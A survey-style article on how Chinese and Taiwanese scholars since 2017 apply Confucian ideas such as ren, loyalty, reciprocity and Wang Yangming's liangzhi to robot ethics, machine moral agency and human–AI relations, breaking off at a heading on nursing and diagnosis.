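# Confucian approaches to AI ethics in Chinese-language scholarship

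## The Confucian ideas, the scholars and the start of the debate in 2017

Confucian AI ethics is Chinese-language writing, most of it in academic journals, that applies the thought of Confucius (551–479 BCE) and his successors to artificial intelligence. The scholars who write it work mainly in mainland China and Taiwan. They ask how machines should act, whether a machine could be a moral being, and how people should live with machines. Some are specialists in Chinese philosophy who are new to AI, while others are philosophers of technology who draw on the Confucian classics along with other sources.

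Chinese-language scholarship on Confucian approaches to AI ethics dates from about 2017, the year of the Chinese government's national plan for AI. Confucian studies were on the rise at the time. In *近十年来儒学研究的客观评估*, an assessment of the field's previous ten years, Huang Yushun (黄玉顺, 2024) describes a change from unofficial activity, which scholars took up on their own initiative, to a mainstream ideology. Huang writes about the field as a whole, not AI, but the change may help explain why editors were willing to publish articles about robots by scholars who had spent their careers on the classics.

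### The ideas

Ren (仁), humaneness or benevolence, is the central Confucian virtue. The *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius and his disciples, gives no single definition of it. When a disciple asks about ren, Confucius answers "love people" (12.22), and another passage describes respect for parents and elder brothers as its root (1.2). In *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, an introduction to Chinese views of AI ethics, Di Toro (2026) points out that the character combines "person" and "two", reflecting the idea that people become humane only in their dealings with others. In the AI debate, ren is relevant to what help a machine owes people and whether a robot companion could make its user a better person. Filial piety is important in the tradition but rarely appears in lists of values for AI. Di Toro notes that contemporary thinkers leave it out because it is so closely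 tied to human families and their feelings.

One of Confucius's disciples sums up the master's way as zhong and shu (*Analects* 4.15). Zhong (忠), loyalty, is what a minister owes a ruler (3.19). In robot ethics it means doing the duties of one's role, so it determines what a machine with a job, such as a self-driving car with passengers aboard, should put first. Shu (恕), reciprocity, means not doing to others what one would not want oneself (15.24), and writers on AI use it to ask what a machine must not do. A machine has no wants of its own, so a rule for robots has to refer to human preferences instead. JeeLoo Liu built a set of robot rules from zhong, shu and ren, and the Chinese translation of these rules in 2018 set off much of the later argument.

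Zhongyong (中庸), the mean, is acting with neither excess nor deficiency as the situation requires. Confucius praises it as the highest virtue (*Analects* 6.29), and a short classic, the *Zhongyong*, is named after it. The idea is relevant to how a machine should decide when a fixed rule would give a bad result. Song emphasizes a similar idea, acting as time and context require, in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*.

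Scholars now compare people with machines in terms taken from Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BCE. He wrote that the difference between people and beasts is slight, and that most people lose it (*Mencius* 4B19). This is the human–animal distinction (人禽之辨). When machines replace beasts in the comparison, the question becomes what people have that a talking, reasoning machine lacks. Mencius's answer starts from compassion (恻隐之心). He wrote that anyone who suddenly sees a small child about to fall into a well feels alarm and distress, and not in order to please the parents or gain a good reputation (2A6). For Mencius, that spontaneous distress is the beginning of ren. Applied to AI, the passage raises the question of whether a machine that responds correctly to suffering but feels nothing can be a moral agent, meaning a being that can act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible.

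Liangzhi (良知) also comes from Mencius, who used the term for what people know without having to think (7A15). The Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming (1472–1529) developed it into the idea of an innate moral knowledge present in every human mind. For AI ethics, the question is whether a machine could ever acquire such knowledge from outside, through code or training.

Xunzi, in the third century BCE, disagreed with Mencius about human nature. He held that people are bad by nature and that morality is artificial (伪), the product of strict education and rules. Di Toro reports that the philosopher Li Chenyang draws on Xunzi to treat AI ethics as mainly a matter of devising effective rules, and on Mencius to argue that an AI system, especially one that works in care or social settings, should have a "heart" (心) before it counts as a moral agent. Di Toro doubts that the second proposal is coherent,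 because the heart in Chinese thought is a bodily organ of feeling as well as a seat of judgement. Confucians can therefore reach different conclusions about moral machines, and a follower of Xunzi has much less reason than a follower of Mencius to rule them out.

The remaining ideas concern how people relate to the rest of the world. The phrase tianrenheyi (天人合一), meaning the unity of heaven (or nature) and humanity, comes from Zhang Zai (1020–1077), a Song dynasty thinker. Writers on AI use it to ask whether technology stands outside the natural order or has to fit into it. Song gives this kind of thinking as one reason some Chinese philosophers are less alarmed about AI than their Western counterparts.

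Zhang Zai also wrote that all people are his siblings and all things his companions, a classic statement of the oneness of all things (万物一体). This is the view that a humane person cares about everything that exists as part of one body. Wang Yangming extended this concern from relatives to birds and beasts, then to plants, and then to stones. If it extends to stones, it can presumably extend to machines, and scholars use the idea to ask whether people and AI could live together as something other than master and tool. But the concern is not equal. In Mencius it begins as affection for one's family, becomes humaneness towards people in general, and ends as care for things (7A45), so machines would seem to be among those that receive the least concern.

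Harmony (和, 和谐) is an ordered relation among things that remain different. In the *Analects*, the noble person harmonises without conforming, and the petty person conforms without harmonising (13.23). Harmony is an answer to the question of how people and machines, or societies with different values, can coexist without one side becoming a copy of the other.

### Where the writing appears and how much of it there is

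Most mainland articles are in CNKI (China National Knowledge Infrastructure), the country's main database of academic papers. CSSCI (Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index) is a selective list of leading journals in the humanities and social sciences. A paper can be in CNKI without its journal being in CSSCI, so figures from the two measure different things.

*中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* (Hou Naizhen 侯乃禎, 2022), a Japanese survey of AI ethics in China that draws mainly on CNKI, gives a good idea of which journals published Confucian work on the subject. Between 2018 and 2020, papers using Confucian thought appeared in 思想与文化 (*Thought and Culture*), 船山学刊 (*Chuanshan Journal*), 文史哲 (*Literature, History and Philosophy*), 哲学分析 (*Philosophical Analysis*), 道德与文明 (*Morality and Civilization*), 学术交流 (*Academic Exchange*) and 中国医学伦理学 (*Chinese Medical Ethics*). Few of these are journals of Confucian studies,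 and they also publish plenty of other AI ethics. For example, *分布式道德机制* (程, 胡 and 陈, 2024), which appeared later in *Philosophical Analysis* and has no Confucian premise in its abstract, proposes letting moral norms emerge from the interaction of many artificial agents and people.

Taiwan's specialist venues include 當代儒學研究 (*Contemporary Confucian Studies*), a journal published twice a year. Its record at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, lists issues up to June 2024. The academy's institute for Chinese literature and philosophy is a centre for research on the Confucian tradition.

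The mainland centres differ in focus. Shandong University, where Huang is based, has an advanced institute for Confucian studies. Fu Changzhen, who writes on Confucian ethics and robots, works at East China Normal University in Shanghai. The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, a body of scientists and engineers, set up an AI ethics committee in 2019, according to Hou. That committee and the Berggruen Research Center at Peking University held a forum on digital governance in Hangzhou, which the Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance* describes as the third in an annual series. Fudan University in Shanghai has an institute for the ethics of science and technology and the human future.

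The surrounding literature is large. Wuhan University Library's *人文社科领域人工智能研究论文及基金项目分析* (2021) counted 6,188 CSSCI articles on AI in the humanities and social sciences from 2017 to September 2021, with rapid growth after the state plan of July 2017. *中国人工智能研究热点与趋势*, a study from the University of Science and Technology of China, covers CSSCI papers from 2017 to 2023 and dates the surge to 2018. Philosophy was one of the four leading fields, along with management, education and law.

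Counts of articles on AI ethics alone are much smaller. Jiang (2025), in *Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics*, collected 844 CNKI articles from 2015 to 2024 by researchers at Chinese institutions. Di Toro's search of CNKI for "AI ethics" (人工智能伦理) found 151 articles for January to June 2025. The two searches used different filters, so they give only a rough indication that publication is accelerating.

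None of these counts separates out the Confucian papers. Jiang had a language model sort the articles by the problems they raise, the remedies they propose and the actors they discuss, and treated Confucianism as cultural background that might explain the results. The closest available figure comes from Hou's survey, which covers July 2017 to January 2021 and does not claim to be complete. It discusses nine papers that work with Confucian ideas, one of them the translation of Liu. The true number for those years is certainly higher, but nothing suggests that Confucian papers were more than a small part of Chinese AI ethics. The counts also include little work from Taiwan, whose journals are mostly not listed in the mainland's indexes.

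### Duan Weiwen and the beginnings in 2017

Duan Weiwen, a philosopher of technology at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote one of the early papers of the boom, 《人工智能时代的价值审度与伦理调适》 ("Examining values and adjusting ethics in the age of AI"). It appeared in the last 2017 issue of Renmin University's journal.

According to Hou, Duan argues that an AI system may look like an agent but lacks a will of its own, self-awareness and free will. Duan calls it a "quasi-subject" because its designers have made it imitate how a person functions. He also argues that the basic ethical relation runs from a controller, through the AI and its designer, to the ordinary user, rather than simply between humanity and AI.

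Duan wants responsibility for control kept separate from responsibility for design, to protect people's rights when an artificial agent causes trouble. Suppose a bank buys a system that scores loan applications, and the system turns down someone who should have had the loan. The bank is the controller, the software company is the designer, and the applicant is in the user's place. On Duan's view, somebody has to find out whether the fault lay in how the company built the system or in how the bank used it, rather than just conclude that "the AI" treated the applicant unfairly. Duan also calls for "responsible innovation" (负责任的创新), by which he means that designers must consider society and humanity as a whole, not just their customers.

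The scheme is clearest when different people hold the different positions. A company that designs, runs and constantly updates its own model is both designer and controller, so the two responsibilities have to be distinguished within a single organisation.

Luo and Li also use the label in the later *基于道德调节机制的人工智能责任伦理何以可能*, which describes AI's moral character as advancing from instrument to cooperating subject to quasi-subject, with a growing power to shape how people judge and behave. For them it is an advanced stage, whereas Duan uses the word to stress how far a machine falls short of a person. Both arguments end in a theory of responsibility, and neither Luo and Li's abstract nor Hou's summary of Duan draws on Confucius.

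Hou discusses Duan under the general question of whether AI is a subject, and covers the specialists in Chinese thought in separate sections. Duan's relations also differ in kind from those in Confucian ethics, though the shared emphasis on relations might suggest a Confucian influence. The five classical Confucian relations are between ruler and official, father and son, husband and wife, elder and younger brother, and friend and friend. Di Toro explains that each carries duties in both directions. For example, a son owes his father respect, and the father owes him love and an education. In Confucian ethics, people become good by living in such relations. Duan uses positions such as that of user to establish who is responsible for what, and holding one doesn't make someone a better person.

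Roger Ames, a philosopher at Peking University, approached the subject from Confucianism in a public lecture on 30 November 2017. He reads Confucianism as "role ethics", in which people perfect themselves through roles such as parent, teacher and friend. Wenhui Daily (2017), the Shanghai newspaper that organised the event with Fudan University, printed the discussion. Yao Xinzhong, dean of philosophy at Renmin University, asked whether people would still need traditional roles to know who they were if robots took over most work and responsibilities. Ames replied that a robot's instructions come from human designers, and wondered whether a Confucian logic could serve as those instructions. He expected role ethics to survive in outline, but was less sure that dealings with robots could produce the feelings between father and daughter, lovers or friends. He thought relations with robots would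 be cooler but would still count as relations.

This exchange came at the end of a lecture on individualism, and Ames did not work out what the instructions would be. But it raised the questions of whether designers can program Confucian roles and whether a machine can be a party to a Confucian relationship. Later scholars discussed both at length. In the lecture, Ames also objected to translating 和 as "harmony" because the English word suggests fixed proportions. He said 和 means the fullest coordination of differences, and he used the family as his model for it.

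Duan's later career shows little movement in that direction. Berggruen Institute's *Weiwen Duan* profile lists books on cyberspace, the foundations of science and the ethics of "information civilization" (2020). It also describes a plan to study facial recognition in light of other societies' attitudes and China's "own cultural and philosophical background", but does not mention Confucianism or otherwise refer to tradition. On this evidence, Duan is a leading Chinese writer on AI ethics but not a Confucian one, though he belongs to the same professional circles as the Confucians. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (杨, 陈 and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan report on the risks of superintelligence, lists both Duan and Fu Changzhen among its expert advisers.

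Plenty of work falls between the two. Wang and Zhang, in *从科学文化看人工智能发展的“可能”与“应当”*, appeal to traditional maxims such as governing technique by the Way (以道驭术) and following nature, which come at least as much from Daoism as from Confucius. Xia, in *人工智能伦理治理范式*, wants a "symbiosis" of values, based on mutual benefit and mutual recognition, to replace the "alignment" of AI with human values. This sounds much like Confucian harmony, but the journal's summary does not trace it to any Confucian source.

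A reasonable test is whether an argument would still stand without its Confucian premise. Duan's would, but that of Gan Chunsong, a specialist in Confucianism who wrote on AI in 2019, would not. According to Di Toro, Gan holds that one studies in order to become a person (学以成人), through the joys and frustrations of learning and the bond between teacher and pupil. Handing education over to an AI system would therefore destroy education's social function, even if the system taught every lesson correctly. In Duan's scheme, there would be little to hold anyone responsible for if a tutoring program made no mistakes.

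## 2018 to 2020: rules for robots and the line between people and machines

JeeLoo Liu (刘纪璐) is a philosopher at California State University, Fullerton. Liu wrote 《儒家机器人伦理》 ("Confucian Robotic Ethics") in English for a 2017 conference in Hong Kong, and *Thought and Culture* published a Chinese translation in 2018. It became a longer project, and Carnegie Corporation of New York's *2019 Andrew Carnegie Fellows Recipient* records a fellowship for it. Liu asks which principles engineers should build into robots that may one day make moral decisions of their own. The answer is three rules in order of priority, which Hou sets out along these lines:

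1. Loyalty (zhong): a robot must fulfil its assigned role before anything else.
2. Reciprocity (shu): a robot should not impose on people what they would most dislike, if it has another option.
3. Humaneness (ren): a robot must help people who are trying to become morally better, unless that would break the rule of loyalty or reciprocity. It must refuse to help with projects that would bring out the evil in people.

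Liu (2023) explains the reasoning more fully in *Confucian robotic ethics*, an English version that expands the list to seven rules. Loyalty comes first because artificial intelligence could become very powerful, and Liu wants each machine confined to a job. For the reciprocity rule, designers would have to supply a ranking of human preferences, with harm to people near the bottom. Liu suggests that people may find radical injustice even worse than physical harm, and accepts that a robot with a suitable role might conceivably join an uprising against it. Under the humaneness rule, a robot helps by responding to a person's explicit request, rather than deciding for itself what would be good for them.

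### Why Liu rejects the alternatives

Liu tests the rules mainly on two versions of the trolley problem. In the standard case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Most people would pull the lever but not push the man.

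The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov proposed that a robot must never injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. In the trolley problem, a robot breaks this law whether or not it pulls the lever. Liu cites an experiment by Alan Winfield and colleagues in which a robot had to keep other robots, standing in for people, from falling into a hole. It succeeded when one "person" was in danger, but when there were two, it hesitated in almost half the trials and both fell in. Asimov later added a law that puts humanity as a whole above individuals, but Liu considers it dangerous, because people have used the good of "humanity" to justify eugenics and ethnic cleansing.

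A Kantian robot would treat people as ends and never merely as means, so it would refuse to push the man. It would also have to act only in ways that could be a universal law for robots. Liu expects this rule to paralyse the robot when it must decide whether to pull the lever, because it has no intuition about which choices could be universal and would need vast amounts of data on what would happen if every robot did the same. Liu also takes up the philosopher Ryan Tonkens's objection that, for Kant, a moral agent is an end in itself, so anyone who builds one to serve people is already treating it as a mere means.

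Utilitarian robots would choose whatever produces the most benefit or prevents the most harm. Liu points to a study by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but preferred not to buy one. Liu's deeper worry is that utilitarianism is tolerable in people only because their reluctance keeps them from following it completely, and a machine would have no such reluctance.

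### What a Confucian robot would do

Liu holds that a robot driving the trolley has a duty to cause the least harm available, so loyalty requires it to pull the lever, and one person dies instead of five. A robot that is only a passer-by has no duty to intervene. Reciprocity then favours inaction, even though five people die, because pulling the lever would impose death on the person on the side track.

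Liu says that the robot on the footbridge would never push the man, whatever its role, but the rules don't obviously lead to this result. If a railway safety supervisor's duty at the lever is to cause the least harm, and loyalty outranks reciprocity, the same duty would seem to require a robot in that role to push the man. Liu could reply that no proper role includes throwing people off bridges. That is plausible, but the limit would then come from an idea of what roles may require, not from the ranking of the rules.

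The self-driving car raises a similar problem. Liu says that its job is to keep the person inside safe, so it should not crash into a tree to save a school bus or several pedestrians. This would reassure buyers. But the trolley driver's role was to minimise deaths overall, and the idea of loyalty doesn't explain why the car's role is different. Whoever defines the role has already made the moral choice, and a city's transport department might define it very differently from a car company.

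In a 2018 article that Hou summarises, Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, imagines a car that must choose between its passengers and a pedestrian who has broken the traffic rules. Zhao thinks that no rule will satisfy people until the technology can protect both. Others have kept looking for a Confucian solution. In *A Confucian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Sui and Sunday Grève apply one to a kind of trolley problem that they think earlier writers neglected.

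### Two critics and Liu's later work

Wu Tongli (吴童立, 2020), writing in *Literature, History and Philosophy*, objects that the trolley and car cases are too simple to test a moral theory. There might be good reason for a car to protect a pregnant woman or a child on the road over its own passengers, and Liu's rule does not allow for this. Designers could add protecting pregnant women and children to the car's duties, but they would have to keep adding exceptions as new cases came up.

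Wu calls Liu's position an "ideal" faith in rules. It assumes that someone can design a rational system of rules for every moral situation, and that a robot that strictly follows them will avoid moral danger. Wu also thinks Liu misreads Confucius, for whom zhong, shu and ren all concern how a person responds to the particular circumstances of a community. Wu argues that Liu reduces zhong to sticking to one's role, shu to a list of forbidden acts, and ren to a ban on helping evil and a requirement to ask people's permission before doing good.

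Wu ends this defence of context by arguing that an AI which can judge a situation independently and adjust its rules to fit has real autonomy and should count as a moral agent.

Fang Xudong (方旭东, 2020), a specialist in Chinese philosophy at East China Normal University, made two objections in *Chinese Medical Ethics*. The first is that keeping a robot from acting on its own judgement would mean holding its intelligence so low that it would be just a machine. This seems too strong, because limiting what a robot may do doesn't have to limit what it can understand, and some of Liu's rules require a great deal of understanding. To refuse help with an evil project, for example, a robot has to work out the intentions of the person asking.

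Fang's second objection is harder to answer. A robot that puts its role first may be indifferent to everything outside it, whereas Confucians admire people who act from ren or conscience. Fang's example is Mencius's child about to fall into a well. Suppose a delivery robot is passing. Rescuing children isn't part of its role, and if stopping would delay a parcel, loyalty counts against stopping. Reciprocity forbids the robot to inflict harm, but it inflicts none by going past. The humaneness rule requires it to help people who ask for help in becoming better, and the child hasn't asked for anything. So the robot may save the child if it has time, but no rule requires it to. Asimov's law would have required the rescue because it also forbids harm through inaction, but Liu dropped that part of the law to avoid paralysis at the lever.

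Liu does not mention either critic in the 2023 chapter, though some of the changes are relevant to their criticisms. Liu now describes Confucian ethics as a form of virtue ethics that has to be converted into rules by a "liberal interpretation", which concedes part of Wu's point. Under the four new rules, a robot should be trustworthy, flexible, humble and respectful. Flexibility means assessing the situation and making the most appropriate decision, which Liu wants the robot to learn from many examples of how virtuous people behave.

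A rule of flexibility could meet both critics' objections if it could override the robot's role. The delivery robot could then judge that saving the child was most appropriate. But Liu doesn't say where flexibility ranks, and the passer-by at the lever still does nothing. Liu also generally prefers that robots choose inaction when either choice would cause harm. That allows a rescue at the well, where saving the child hurts nobody, but the robot still has no clear duty to attempt it.

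Liu's other work comes closer to Wu's position. According to Di Toro, Liu (2022) proposes in *Human-in-the-Loop Ethical AI for Care Robots and Confucian Virtue Ethics* that programmers create an environment in which the machine can learn to act ethically. In *Survey for Confucian Robotic Ethics project*, Liu asks the public which virtue should take priority when two conflict, such as loyalty and humaneness, or obedience and righteousness. The cases include robot-assisted suicide and whether a robot may lie. The original ranking had put loyalty above humaneness, so the survey reopens a question the three rules were supposed to settle.

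### What people have that robots lack

Liu accepts that robots can't have the innate moral feelings Mencius described, but thinks they could still be artificial moral agents if they functioned in the right way. Other Confucian scholars disagreed. The Confucius Academy (孔学堂) devoted its 2018 winter debate to whether the human–animal distinction applies to robots, and several speakers published their papers in *Chuanshan Journal* the following year.

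Dai Maotang and Zuo Hui (戴茂堂, 左辉) made the most direct argument. As Hou reports it, they held that robots have no self-consciousness and therefore no free will. Because morality depends on the autonomy of a free will, they concluded, a robot can never develop a moral consciousness. The argument requires no Confucian premises and owes more to Kant than to Mencius, who found the beginnings of morality in feeling.

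Wu Genyou (吴根友) and Dong Ping (董平) were more interested in the reasons for drawing the line. Wu Genyou argues that people should be distinguished from machines to prevent technology from alienating people and making society more unequal. Dong compares this with the old distinction between people and beasts, which served to emphasise human dignity and the value of life, and wants AI to develop with the same purpose. Neither argument depends on what machines can do, so Wu Genyou's concern about inequality would still apply if a robot became conscious, whereas Dai and Zuo would have to reconsider their position.

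Fu Changzhen (付长珍, 2019) gave the debate a more distinctly Confucian argument in *Philosophical Analysis*, in an article that asks whether robots could have empathy. Fu separates reacting to an emotional situation from having a natural feeling. People do both. A robot's emotions are probably only reactions to different situations, so it lacks the capacity for empathy on which a human sense of responsibility rests. Consider a care robot that lowers its voice when a patient starts to cry. On Fu's view it has responded correctly, but nothing in it is distressed. (Fu's later paper 《见与未见》 (2026) looks for the roots of this kind of feeling in the body.)

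This fits the passage about the well, where the onlooker's alarm is spontaneous, better than an argument from free will does. However, the onlooker can report feeling alarm, while people have to judge from the outside whether a robot feels anything. Fu's conclusion may well be true of the robots of 2019, but showing that it must be true of every possible machine would require a theory of feeling.

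It is also unclear whether the distinction will matter to users. Chen Xiaoping, the computer scientist who heads the AI ethics committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, reported on experiments with Jiajia, a conversational robot from the University of Science and Technology of China. Participants didn't mistake Jiajia for a person, but they also felt clearly that it wasn't a thing. Chen suggested that a third kind of being might be emerging. In 2020 Chen added that people don't usually care whether the emotions a robot shows are real, and asked whether society should accept this tendency or correct it. Fu's argument is a reason to correct it, at least where someone relies on a robot to take responsibility and not just to be pleasant company.

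### From oneness to friendship

Two 2020 papers start from the oneness of all things rather than the differences between people and machines. Zhu Cheng (朱承), in *Academic Exchange*, argues that people should see AI and humanity as a unity. Zhu reasons that AI is an extension of human will because people made it by imitating themselves, and that it joins people to the things around them because it is also an object in the world. Much of this is equally true of simple tools such as hammers, so the argument gives people a reason not to regard technology as alien but leaves open whether AI deserves different treatment from other tools.

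Peng Guoxiang (彭国翔), writing in *Morality and Civilization*, attributes fear of AI to anthropocentrism, the assumption that AI is only a tool for people to control and use. Insisting on this from the start rules out living together with AI. The idea of oneness is a reason to doubt this assumption. Peng proposes that people regard an AI with consciousness and feelings as a human-like creature, which need not be a threat and might become a friend.

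Peng's appeal to oneness probably doesn't establish that AI could be a friend. Wang Yangming's concern extends to stones, which people don't befriend, and it allows people to use the things they care about. In the *Chuanxilu*, the record of his teaching, Wang says that people care about both plants and animals, yet can bear to feed plants to animals and to kill animals to feed their parents. At most, oneness shows that AI is not *merely* a tool. Whether it could be a friend depends on Peng's condition that the AI is conscious and has feelings. Many people with no interest in Wang Yangming would also agree that an AI meeting that condition is more than a tool.

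Peng's and Fu's views are therefore closer than they seem. Fu says that robots react without feeling, while Peng is talking about a machine that does feel. One could accept both views and conclude that today's robots are not candidates for friendship but that some future machine might be. Peng and Fu would disagree only if Fu's argument applied to all machines, or if Peng wanted people to adopt the friendly attitude before knowing whether a machine could feel.

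Confucian friendship also requires more than being conscious and harmless. Di Toro cites the *Analects*' advice not to befriend people who are not one's equals (1.8), and work by Zhu Qin and colleagues, who see friendship as a way of becoming a better person and think social robots could help with this. Li Chenyang also sees room for AI in the tradition, because graded love allows for different degrees of moral attainment, so a machine wouldn't have to be a sage to count as a moral agent.

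Commercial chatbots may be a poor example of such a friend. In *A Confucian Critique of AI (Perpetual) Friendship*, Wang (2026) notes that companies advertise them as a "best friend" that offers support around the clock to relieve loneliness. Wang distinguishes a lack of social connection from the solitude that Confucians value for self-cultivation. A companion that fills all of a person's time alone could ease the lack of connection but interfere with that solitude.

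Peng's argument also gives little reason to think that AI is safe. Giving up anthropocentrism will remove any unfounded fear it causes, but that won't be enough if a conscious AI has aims that conflict with human ones.

### Are Chinese philosophers less afraid of AI?

Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China centre, argues more broadly that there has been "much less panic" in China than in the West about the existential risk of AI, and that China's philosophical traditions help to explain this. None of the three main traditions, Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism, puts human beings above the rest of the universe. The *Book of Changes* (*I Ching*), which influenced both Confucians and Daoists, treats change and uncertainty as normal. All three traditions also emphasise self-cultivation, so philosophers tend to look for the source of the problem in people. Song adds that many Chinese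 philosophers don't believe machines will become more intelligent than humans.

The Berggruen Institute had brought some of these philosophers together with AI scientists. Its *When AI Meets Chinese Philosophers* describes a workshop at Peking University with sixteen speakers. It records the view that AI could not yet threaten human existence, but also plenty of concern about biased algorithms, cyberattacks and the dominance of great powers. The institute also reports that Zhao Tingyang, at another of its dialogues, called the use of AI in weapons the most dangerous threat and proposed a world political system to restrain high-risk actions. According to Hou, Zhao thinks that a superintelligence able to invent languages and reflect on its whole system would be like a god and would take away humanity's place in the world. Zhao therefore wants designers to give AI a program for destroying itself.

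Song's essay gives reasons to doubt the explanation, at least for Confucianism. Song says that Confucian scholars seem the most alarmed, because robots in the family and in elder care threaten the blood ties and family norms on which Confucianism rests. Song also says that a human-centred outlook is still prevalent in rapidly industrialising China. If so, the traditional alternative can't explain much about how the general public feels. Song cites no survey of public opinion, so the essay is better evidence of what a group of philosophers think than of what people across China think. Disbelief in superintelligence is a different kind of reason, because it is a prediction about technology and could change quickly.

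According to Di Toro, Gan Chunsong (干春松) raises concerns about education in a 2019 essay and also warns that biotechnology could undermine the Chinese family by weakening blood ties and traditional roles. Gan proposes that philosophers work with scientists and offer values such as affection for relatives and filial piety for humanity's future development.

Liu is among those who leave filial piety out of their rules for AI, and argues that a robot with an exclusive attachment to its designer or adoptive parents could be a great danger to society. This is compatible with Gan's position, because Liu is describing the character of a robot, while Gan is describing the family life that robots should not replace. A care robot could follow all seven of Liu's rules and look after an elderly man well, yet still leave his children with less reason to visit.

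## 2021 to 2026: moral minds, medicine, mourning and robots with bodies

In Taiwan, much of the discussion of AI and Chinese thought grew out of forums that Ip Wing-huen (葉永烜), an astronomer at National Central University, started in 2020 with the university's philosophy institute. According to the university's *《人本AI的東方觀點》 開啟華文界AI與人文精神對話的起點*, Ip felt that the East had taken up AI ethics later than Europe and America, and that the subject needed Eastern moral ideas for balance. In March 2024 the institute founded a research centre for humanistic AI. That August the university launched 《人本AI的東方觀點》 ("Eastern perspectives of humanistic AI"), a 247-page collection edited by the philosopher Lu Jingzhong (陸敬忠).

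"Eastern" here covers much more than Confucianism, and some of the contributors also draw on Western philosophy. At the launch, the philosopher Lin Congyi (林從一) used Hegel's account of master and slave to suggest that people and AI could escape a contest over who is master if people built AI that can explain itself and talk with them as a partner. The programme in National Central University's *Challenges in AI Ethics* (2025) lists a keynote by JeeLoo Liu on humaneness in robot ethics, alongside Daoist and Buddhist talks. Huang Chongxiu (黃崇修) presented a "thinking module" for robots that draws on early Confucian and Daoist accounts of human existence. Liang Fencheng (梁奮程) discussed how AI understands, misunderstands or is biased about Confucianism. A round table addressed robots for elder care, a natural subject for Confucians, but its three titles refer to Buddhism, Chinese medicine and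 the philosophy of care.

### Wang Yangming's mind and the artificial moral agent

《論儒家的「道德主體」與AI作為「人工道德主體」之差異》 ("How the Confucian moral agent differs from AI as an artificial one") reviews the supporting, opposing and intermediate positions on whether a machine can be a moral agent. It then compares such a machine, on three points, with the mind as Wang Yangming understood it.

On consciousness, the article contrasts the mind's original substance (心之本體) with an artificial consciousness. Wang Yangming identified that substance with liangzhi, so he would not have recognised a mind that is conscious first and acquires a morality only later. On responsiveness, the article contrasts a mind that is stirred by things with a "behaviourist" agent, which counts as an agent because of how it behaves. On self-examination, it contrasts a person who reflects with a checking procedure. For example, a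 hospital scheduling program that reviews its own rota for unfairness compares the rota with a standard from its designers or its training. For Wang Yangming, liangzhi is itself the standard, and people who find themselves at fault are ashamed.

Someone who believes in artificial moral agents could accept all three differences. A behaviourist definition leaves out inner life on purpose, because people deciding which machines need moral constraints can observe only what the machines do. The comparison shows that a machine isn't a moral agent in Wang Yangming's sense, but not that it isn't one in the behaviourist sense. This may not trouble the author, who mainly wants philosophers to return to what makes people distinctive instead of drifting towards practical uses such as digital humanities.

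《人工智能体能否成为道德主体?》 ("Can an AI agent be a moral subject?", 2026) reaches the same conclusion from Marx rather than Wang Yangming. It argues that moral agency comes from material production, through which people change both the world and themselves, and that AI stands outside the social relations that production creates. It also warns that handing moral judgement to machines would hide who really holds power.

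Another Confucian argument, based on the continuation of life (生生) and love of kin (親親), treats AI as a source of danger. AI may make people richer, but it brings unpredictable risks, and Confucians should be wary of them because their tradition is devoted to continuing life. Love of kin is the most basic human experience, prior even to moral reasoning. A machine might acquire some kind of moral emotions from data, but it is doubtful whether it could love its family.

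Both steps are open to question. The phrase 生生 comes from a commentary on the *Book of Changes*, where it defines change itself, and Song cites the same classic to explain why Chinese philosophers are calm about AI. A rule of being wary of every unpredictable risk would also have stopped most of modern medicine. Lacking love of kin doesn't make a machine dangerous, and Liu feared the opposite, a robot attached exclusively to its own "parents".

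### The ox and the sheep

Fu Changzhen argued in 2019 that robots react to emotional situations without feeling anything. Fu's 《见与未见》 ("Seeing and unseen"), published in *Academic Monthly* in June 2026, is about how moral feeling starts in people. Its main example is a story from the *Mencius* (1A7). King Xuan of Qi sees an ox on its way to slaughter, can't bear its trembling, and tells his men to use a sheep instead. Mencius asks why, if the king pitied an innocent animal going to its death, he chose between an ox and a sheep. Mencius then explains that the king had seen the ox but not the sheep.

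Fu builds a theory on this answer. Chinese distinguishes looking (视) from seeing (见), and the *Great Learning*, a Confucian classic, observes that people whose minds are elsewhere look without seeing. For Fu, seeing involves the whole person, who must be physically present, and it sets off a feeling before any reasoning begins. Another story from the *Mencius* (3A5) shows such a feeling leading to action. In ancient times a man left his dead parent in a ditch. When he passed by later, foxes and flies were eating the body. He broke into a sweat, looked away, and then went home for tools and buried it. His sense of duty grew out of his distress. Fu also follows Wang Yangming in treating action as part of seeing, so a man who noticed the body and walked on would not really have seen it.

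But the sheep, which the king had not seen, still died, and a robot that worked like the king would favour whoever was in range of its cameras. If two residents of a care home fell at the same time, it would go to the one it could see, even if the other was worse hurt. Fu is aware of the general problem and cites the philosopher He Huaihong, who holds that compassion gives morality its first impulse but not its final justification. In a footnote, Fu also quotes the twelfth-century Confucian Zhu Xi, who thought that the king's partial response was appropriate for animals, but that nobody could bear to kill innocent people just because they were out of sight. So something besides seeing has to protect people who are out of sight. Fu looks to ritual and moral education to guide compassion, though a plain rule might work better for a robot.

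Zhu's note raises a further difficulty for robots. He says the mind is whole before it sees anything, and that seeing only stirs it. If he is right, a machine with cameras and limbs would meet occasions for compassion but still lack it.

Fu turns to AI only at the end, writing that a machine's emotions should arise in the loop between perceiving and acting, rather than be a reasoning module or a system of labels. This is an argument against robots that classify a face as "sad" and look up a suitable reply. Fu doesn't specify what body, sensors or training would do better. Nor does Fu explain how to tell a robot that feels from one that merely reacts well, which was the distinction that mattered in 2019.

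The demand for a body isn't specifically Confucian either. Yang Ying-chien (楊穎茜, 2023), in 《人工智慧是否「具有思想」?》 ("Does artificial intelligence 'have thoughts'?"), derives it from the German philosopher Edmund Husserl. Yang argues that AI can think and possess systematic knowledge, but doesn't yet have thoughts, because thoughts require the perceptual experience of a living body. The more Confucian part of Fu's theory is the claim that morality begins with being moved by what is in front of us.

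### Nursing and diagnosis

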